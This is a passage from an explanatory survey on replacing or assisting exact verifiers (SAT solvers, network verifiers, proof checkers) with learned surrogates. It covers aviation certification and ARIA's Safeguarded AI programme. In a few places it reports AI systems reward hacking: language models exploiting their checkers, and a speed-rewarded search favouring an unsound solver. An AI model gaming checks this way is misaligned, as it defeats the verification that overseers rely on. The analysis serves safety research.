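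A team looking for bugs in many programs may care more about false alarms than missed bugs, and so recheck the "unsafe" verdicts instead of the "safe" ones. This removes the false alarms but isn't sound, because programs wrongly judged safe are never rechecked.

The rule that decides when to hand a case over must itself be exact. The pendulum monitor used a learned rule, which let some false "safe" verdicts through, whereas the ACAS Xu hybrids check each case against a stored list of exceptions.

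Selsam and Bjørner describe an exact way to use predictions about which clauses matter. They gave Z3 only the clauses that a network scored as most likely to be part of a contradiction. If those clauses contradict each other, the whole formula is UNSAT, because adding the other clauses can't remove the contradiction. Otherwise, Z3 runs again with twice as many clauses. Starting from 1% of the clauses, Z3 reaches the whole formula in at most seven doublings, so even a useless prediction can't cause a wrong verdict.

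On artificial graph-colouring problems with very small contradictions, this could speed up Z3 by almost any factor. Real problems rarely have such small contradictions, and the contradictions are much harder to predict when the problems come from many sources.

### Proving the surrogate correct

An engineer could instead try to prove that the surrogate never gives a false "safe" verdict, and then let it run alone. For a SAT surrogate, an exact solver would search for a formula that the network calls UNSAT and an assignment that satisfies it. If no such pair exists among formulas of a given size, the network is sound at that size. The engineer would need to do the proof only once, however many formulas the surrogate then handled.

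Proving NeuroSAT sound this way is far out of reach. On a 40-variable formula, its vectors take on about 900,000 intermediate values, while an ACAS Xu network has only 300 hidden units and was still difficult for Reluplex. The proof would also fail, because NeuroSAT makes many errors and verifying a network doesn't correct them.

The prospects are better for networks with a few numerical inputs, where the engineer can prove a simple property that is enough for safety. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, gives the example of a car that follows another and uses a network to control its braking. The proof has three parts:

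1. A network verifier proves that if the gap is larger than v²/2B, where v is the relative speed and B is a fixed braking rate, the network brakes at a rate of at least B.
2. A second proof translates this property from the scaled numbers that the network handles into real distances and speeds.
3. A theorem prover shows that any controller with the property keeps the gap above zero.

The network must have the property in the first part, but it doesn't have to match the controller it replaced. The same was true of the VerticalCAS networks and their table.

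Even small networks can be too hard for current tools to verify, though. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested several network verifiers in *SoundnessBench* on networks with at most 75 inputs, allowing 100 seconds per property. For networks with two convolutional layers, a standard design for images, the best tool proved only 32.5% of the properties for which strong attacks had found no violation. Their training method makes these networks unusually hard to verify, and some of the unproved properties may be false. But a surrogate for a serious verification task would normally be much larger than these networks.

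A proof about a network also applies only to the weights it examined. Retraining the surrogate on new cases means starting the proof again.

### Having a language model write the solver

A language model can also write the solver's code. The finished solver is an ordinary program that runs at full speed without a neural network, and a checker can confirm its answers as it would any other solver's. This became practical only recently. In *AutoSAT* (2024), language models asked to write a complete solver produced fewer than 1,000 tokens of code, while even a very simple modern solver needs more than 5,000.

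*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system that improves existing solvers. It started from five solvers entered in the 2024 SAT Competition. In each of 70 cycles, one language model planned changes and another edited the code, which is tens of thousands of lines long. The system then tested the new solver for correctness and speed on the 2024 competition's problems.

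The three best solvers from this process solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 2025 competition's problems, which had not been used in the process. On the same machines, the competition's winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331. Yu and colleagues call the 2025 winners human-designed, but *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) points out that the winner's developers had also used language models to optimise its code.

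This search needed correctness tests. A program that answers UNSAT immediately is faster than any real solver, so a search that rewarded only speed could easily select an unsound program. SATLUTION discarded four variants that failed functional tests or proof checks and 11 others that crashed on some problems.

By 2026 language models could write competitive solvers from scratch. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes a solver with no human-written code. It handles one kind of data besides true/false values and solved nearly as many benchmark problems as Z3 and cvc5, another mature solver. In September, *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) presented a linear arithmetic solver, written over about a month, that solved more problems than the 2026 competition's winner in that category.

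Producing proofs has been harder than producing fast solvers. The model behind *LLM2SMT* had trouble recording everything that a Lean-checked proof requires, and it needed considerable human guidance. Proof output still fails on some problems, and an engineer who wants a "safe" verdict on those has to trust the model's code.

To be sure of a verdict, the engineer has to check the proof from that particular run, because testing the code on benchmarks is not enough. *Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (2026) says a central challenge is making sure that a model implements the intended algorithm and not just code that works on the available problems. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) similarly warns that a modified solver must keep its meaning and not just compile. SATLUTION's proof checks during development have the same limitation as benchmark tests,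 because a variant that passed every check may still contain a rare bug.

### Exact tools have bugs too

A defender of learned surrogates can fairly object that exact tools also make mistakes. Philipp found defects in solvers and proof checkers, and network verifiers have had serious bugs too. These verifier bugs are hard to notice when only one tool proves a difficult property and nobody can find a violation, because there is nothing to compare the answer with.

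Zhou and colleagues created *SoundnessBench* to solve this problem. They trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points and the right answer everywhere nearby. They kept only the wrong answers that strong automated attacks failed to find, which left 206 hidden violations. Any verifier that certifies one of these 206 cases as safe is wrong.

Three of the four tools tested gave false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave up to 10, depending on their settings, and the 2023 version of Marabou gave 29. Marabou's false-safe rate on this benchmark was 14%, higher than that of several learned surrogates described earlier. The benchmark was designed to provoke such errors, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

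All the false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT concerned networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its average. Both tools rely on the same software library, which was written as if the window always moved by its own width. When the window moved by a different distance, the library computed the wrong limits without reporting an error. The developers corrected the library, and both tools adopted the fix.

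Such a bug is easier to handle than a statistical error rate. Once engineers find the cause, they know which earlier verdicts to recheck, and one fix removes every error with that cause. A trained network's errors aren't confined to an identifiable set of verdicts, and retraining removed few of NeuroSAT's errors.

But this advantage begins only when somebody finds the bug. Until then, the bug may affect every system with a certain feature, which can be worse than a small random error rate. Marabou's developers suspect that its false proofs come from the way it works with another program, Gurobi, but nobody has established the cause. The shared library is also a reason not to treat agreement between two exact tools as confirmation.

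### Checkers with proofs of their own

Certified proof checkers protect against bugs that nobody has found yet. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, consider it nearly infeasible to prove a mature verifier such as Marabou correct, because of its size and complexity. Instead, Marabou produces a proof of each "safe" verdict, and a much simpler program checks it.

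The proof splits the question into cases, according to which of the network's units output zero, until each case is a set of linear equations with upper and lower limits on the variables. For each case, it lists a multiplier for every equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results, and confirms that no values within the limits satisfy the combined equation.

One of Desmartin and colleagues' examples asks whether the output y of a tiny network can lie between 4 and 5. One of the equations is

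2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0,

where f₁ and f₂ are the outputs of two hidden units. The limits say that f₂ is at most 1, f₁ is at least 0 and y is at least 4, so the left side is at most 2 − 0 − 4 = −2 and can't equal zero. The proof needs only a multiplier of 1 for this equation and 0 for the others. Finding the multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes a few lines of arithmetic.

An earlier checker for these proofs used rounded arithmetic and had no correctness proof. Desmartin and colleagues rewrote it with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a language that is also a theorem prover. They proved that if the checker accepts the multipliers, the equations have no solution. They also proved some facts about how the checker handles case splitting, but left a proof of the whole program for future work. The new checker is slower.

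This checker also covers only some of Marabou's verdicts, because it works only for networks built from straight-line pieces, such as ReLUs. It could not have caught any of Marabou's 29 false proofs in *SoundnessBench*, since ten involved units with a smooth curve and 19 involved transformers.

With a certified checker, very little software has to be trusted, but the checker doesn't establish that the engineer's specification is right. Komendantskaya's proof for a car following another assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed. If that car brakes, the two may collide even though the proof is correct, and a network trained on the verifier's verdicts would learn the same assumption.

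## Cost, standards and the argument over replacement

How much computing a surrogate saves depends mostly on which of its verdicts the engineer is willing to trust. Its own speed matters less.

### What a fast screen saves

Suppose a team has 10,000 designs, 95% of them safe, and an exact tool to check them. A perfect network would call 9,500 designs safe and 500 unsafe. If the exact tool must confirm every "safe" verdict, it still runs 9,500 times, so the network avoids at most 5% of the checks. The share of time saved may be even smaller, because the tool can stop at the first violation and often finishes sooner on unsafe designs.

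Real surrogates make errors. The table uses the surrogate from the selection example, which passes 1% of unsafe designs and 95% of safe ones.

| Arrangement | Exact checks | Unsafe designs passed | Safe designs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tool checks every design | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact tool confirms "safe" verdicts | 9,030 | 0 | 475 |
| Exact tool confirms "unsafe" verdicts | 970 | 5 | 0 |
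| Nobody confirms anything | 0 | 5 | 475 |

Confirming only the "safe" verdicts seems to avoid almost 10% of the checks, but about half of that saving comes from safe designs that the network wrongly rejected. Redesigning those 475 designs would probably cost far more than the 475 hours of computing saved. Confirming only the "unsafe" verdicts avoids 90% of the checks but lets five unsafe designs through. The saving is large because most designs are safe and "safe" verdicts go unchecked.

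The result is very different in an automated design search, where most candidates may be unsafe. If 99% of the 10,000 designs are unsafe, the same surrogate passes only 194 for the exact tool to check. This avoids 98% of the exact checks and preserves soundness, but loses five good designs. If the search learned to exploit the network and get half of the unsafe designs past it, the exact tool would have to check 5,045. That would take more time, but the exact tool would still reject every unsafe design.

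The network must also be much faster than the exact tool. OCTAL took about 60% as long as Spot, including graph construction, so screening with it would lengthen the whole job unless it rejected more than 60% of the systems.

### When checking is cheaper than finding

Certificates change the sum because the checker doesn't repeat the search behind a "safe" verdict. Let g be the time a network takes to propose a certificate, k the time the checker takes to accept or reject it, and T the time the exact tool takes. If a share p of designs get a valid certificate and the exact tool handles the rest, the average time per design is

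g + k + (1 − p)T.

This is an improvement whenever g + k is less than pT. In the example, T is 60 minutes. If g and k are one minute each and 90% of the safe designs get a valid certificate, p is 0.855 and the average is 10.7 minutes. The team saves 82% of its time without losing soundness. But if checking takes 50 minutes, the average rises to 59.7 minutes, which saves almost nothing.

A lot therefore depends on k. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann argues that a neural certificate can be checked "far more cheaply than it can be found". Her standard example is a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of a system a number that falls as the system moves, proving that the system settles down. AI does the hard work of finding the function, and the checker stays small.

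The experiments on certificates only partly support this. In neural model checking, the exact check usually took longer than training, and checking a DRAT proof can take longer than finding it. Even a checker of only a few hundred lines can be slow, because reading a 200-terabyte proof takes a long time.

### The case for replacing the exact tool

People who favour surrogates compare them with what engineers can get in practice, which is often no verdict because the verifier times out. In Li and Song's tests, CPAchecker gave no verdict on about 9% of the programs, while the language models always answered. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 made most of its errors on the kind of program that CPAchecker could not decide, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to how it does on the cases where people would most want to use it.

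An "unknown" from a verifier is also useful, because the engineer then knows to simplify the design or add some other protection. The engineer loses that signal if a surrogate replaces the "unknown" with a guess.

A related argument is that the practical alternative to a surrogate is testing, which is not sound either. There is good evidence that testing misses faults. Most of Bak and Tran's batches of simulations missed the collisions between vertically converging aircraft, and some wrong software patches passed every unit test. This doesn't show that a surrogate would have caught the same faults. A failed test demonstrates a real violation, whereas a surrogate's "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm. In the closest thing to a direct comparison, Shum and colleagues' network did better than unit tests, but both were used as rewards for training models, not as safety verdicts. An engineer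 with limited time could sensibly use a surrogate to decide what to test first.

The argument from speed has better support. A monitor on a moving vehicle must produce a result within milliseconds, and the networks for the pendulum, neuron and quadcopter ran that fast with false-safe rates below 1%. Still, a deadline during operation doesn't prevent exact work beforehand, as with the ACAS Xu table or the proof about a car's braking network.

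But proofs done in advance soon take a lot of computation, as the one for HorizontalCAS did even with both aircraft speeds fixed. For systems with many more variables, the only available monitor may be a learned one, and the engineer has to ask what protects the system when that monitor is wrong.

### The case against it

Opponents reply that average accuracy is a poor guide to the rare failures that matter most. Under certification guidance for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If a system runs for n hours without failing, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n per hour. Demonstrating a rate of one in a billion by testing alone would therefore take about three billion hours without failure, or 340,000 years. The tests of the reachability classifiers used 10,000 states each, far too few to demonstrate such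 a low rate.

Nobody has measured such a low error rate for a formal verifier's code either, but a proof covers rare cases as well as common ones.

Another concern is that copies of a network share its errors, so a thousand drones running the same network will all misjudge the same situation. If two checks each miss 1% of unsafe designs independently, together they miss only one in 10,000, but running the same network twice still misses one in 100. Separately trained networks presumably fall in between. The five that voted together on the pendulum did well, though the task was easy and the networks were already accurate individually. Exact tools can share errors too, as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did through a common library.

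The third objection is that people and programs will look for ways to pass any check required before a design is released. It has the most direct experimental support, from the search that defeated NeuroSAT and from the language models that learned to exploit their checkers. The danger is much smaller for a pendulum monitor, because the pendulum's motion isn't optimized to exploit the network's mistakes, but it increases if somebody trains the controller to avoid the monitor's alarms.

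In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says that a trusted proof kernel is much harder for an AI system to "reward hack" than ordinary tests, because a proof must cover all cases. Reward hacking is then more likely to exploit flaws in the specification, which the kernel can't detect.

### What aviation standards ask for

Aviation has separate rules for formal analysis and for machine learning, and a learned surrogate would have trouble with both.

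RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), usually called DO-333, sets the rules for formal analysis. It changes the objectives of those two software standards for developers who use formal methods. Joyce (2011) explained in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, when the supplement was still a draft, that it applies only when formal analysis replaces some of the testing, and that the result must be at least as good as the conventional approach.

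DO-333 also makes soundness part of the definition of a formal method. *Relation to safety standards*, by AbsInt, which sells sound analysis tools, quotes the supplement's requirement that a formal method "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". A network with a false-safe rate of even 0.1% fails this definition. It could still propose certificates, because the checker would then perform the analysis that has to be sound. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* says the supplement greatly improved the prospects for formal methods in certification, but that developers were expected to need more guidance. In 2012 NASA paid Boeing and Rockwell Collins to work out examples.

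The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the fullest guidance on machine learning. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that an AI tool may not need qualification, meaning formal evidence that people can rely on it, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. A network that assists a verifier by writing proofs for a checker could fall under the first rule, while one that replaces the verifier and issues verdicts alone would fall under the second.

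A learned component that flies on the aircraft faces more detailed demands. In its concept paper of March 2024, EASA asks applicants for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit the gap between the error rate measured in development and the rate in operation. One bound in the paper is

gap < √[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n],

where n is the number of training examples, d is the VC dimension, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. For a VC dimension of 10,000, which is modest for a neural network, keeping the gap under one percentage point takes about 1.2 billion examples. EASA concedes that these bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks.

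It therefore suggests bounds from a separate test set, which don't depend on the network's complexity. By a standard inequality, about 26,000 fresh cases are enough to keep the gap between the measured and true error rates within one percentage point at 99% confidence. That is practical, but one percentage point is very large compared with one failure in a billion hours.

Several of EASA's other requirements correspond to problems in the experiments on surrogates:

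- The test data must be independent of the training data, and improving a network after a poor test may mean collecting a new test set.
- Applicants must test the network on cases from outside its normal range and on adversarial cases.
- The network may not go on learning in service, so a surrogate could not keep improving from an exact tool's corrections.

EASA normally prefers real-world test data, but it makes an exception for surrogate models, whose test data may come entirely from a high-fidelity model. If the same exception covered a network trained to imitate a verifier, the verifier could supply all the test labels, though only for cases it can finish.

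The concept paper calls formal methods promising for testing robustness, but says they seem limited to local evaluations, which cover small regions around particular inputs. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 study with Collins Aerospace, applied them to a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last, and likewise concluded that the tools need to scale better.

None of this guidance is final. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In June EASA (2026) released a new issue of the concept paper for comment, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no person present. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency is moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation.

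Industry is writing its own standard for aircraft systems that contain machine learning. The slides for SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists supporting information for June 2027.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes combining three components: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification in that model. For a self-driving car, the model would cover how other road users may move, and the specification might limit the probability of a collision.

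One scale for verifiers runs from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to check. Standardised tests are level 2. Automated searches for failures that also examine the system's internal states are level 5. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the state space it has yet to cover. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero.

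Dalrymple and colleagues therefore accept probabilistic verdicts, provided that the true probability is no higher than the stated one. A surrogate's test accuracy doesn't meet this condition. The confidence intervals for the pendulum networks come closer, but they hold only for states from the same source as the test states, and Dalrymple and colleagues say designers should assume distribution shift will occur.

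Learned components have a large role everywhere except in the final check. The AI system can be an uninterpretable network, and other networks may search for proofs, write parts of the world model, or supply the meaning of concepts that are hard to define, such as harm. A bad proof search only fails to produce a proof, but an error in a learned world model or specification becomes an error in the guarantee.

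According to a footnote in the paper, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37%, even though the proof is perfect. Raising it to 99.9% requires an ε of about one in a million.

### The critics and ARIA's change of plan

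Most criticism concerns the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Dickson also doubts that, even with such rules, anyone could collect data about the starting conditions that is accurate enough to prove strong guarantees.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this objection. They reply that the model should include its own uncertainty, that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit, and that if an AI can carry out complicated and dangerous plans, its world can be modelled well. The first two replies show that a guarantee can be explicit about its uncertainty and assumptions, but not that it will be strong enough to use, as the 37% figure illustrates. The third overlooks that an AI may predict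 the world well without anyone being able to extract and inspect its model. Dalrymple and colleagues also doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours instead, which is safer but makes proofs harder to obtain.

Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that one group of proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. How far this objection applies depends on the property being proved. Dalrymple and colleagues list among the easier early projects DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving that a machine cannot make any sequence on a fixed list doesn't require a model of the human body, but proving that nothing it makes could harm anyone does.

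Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, which is close to soundness. They prove that a system people can trust to be safe in this sense cannot always match or exceed human ability. The proof does not rule out a system that never errs but sometimes declines to answer, as exact verifiers do.

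ARIA's programme has £59 million in funding, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, and ARIA has already dropped the programme's most ambitious aim. When the programme began in 2024, ARIA hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. According to Ammann's plan of May 2026, timely international agreement on this has become less likely. ARIA has also moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools, because general-purpose models improved faster than it had expected. It also cancelled the second phase of its work on physical systems such as supply chains.

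The programme now runs until the end of 2027 and aims to give teams of AI agents the tools to write formally verified software, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects in that area. Ammann points to an earlier American programme in which verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems such as a helicopter. She acknowledges that proof-writing has historically scaled poorly with system size, and is betting that AI will change this.

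In this plan, Ammann has AI propose the proofs and certificates, and a small trusted checker accepts or rejects them. As AI takes over more of the proof work, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme develops ways for people to audit them. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.
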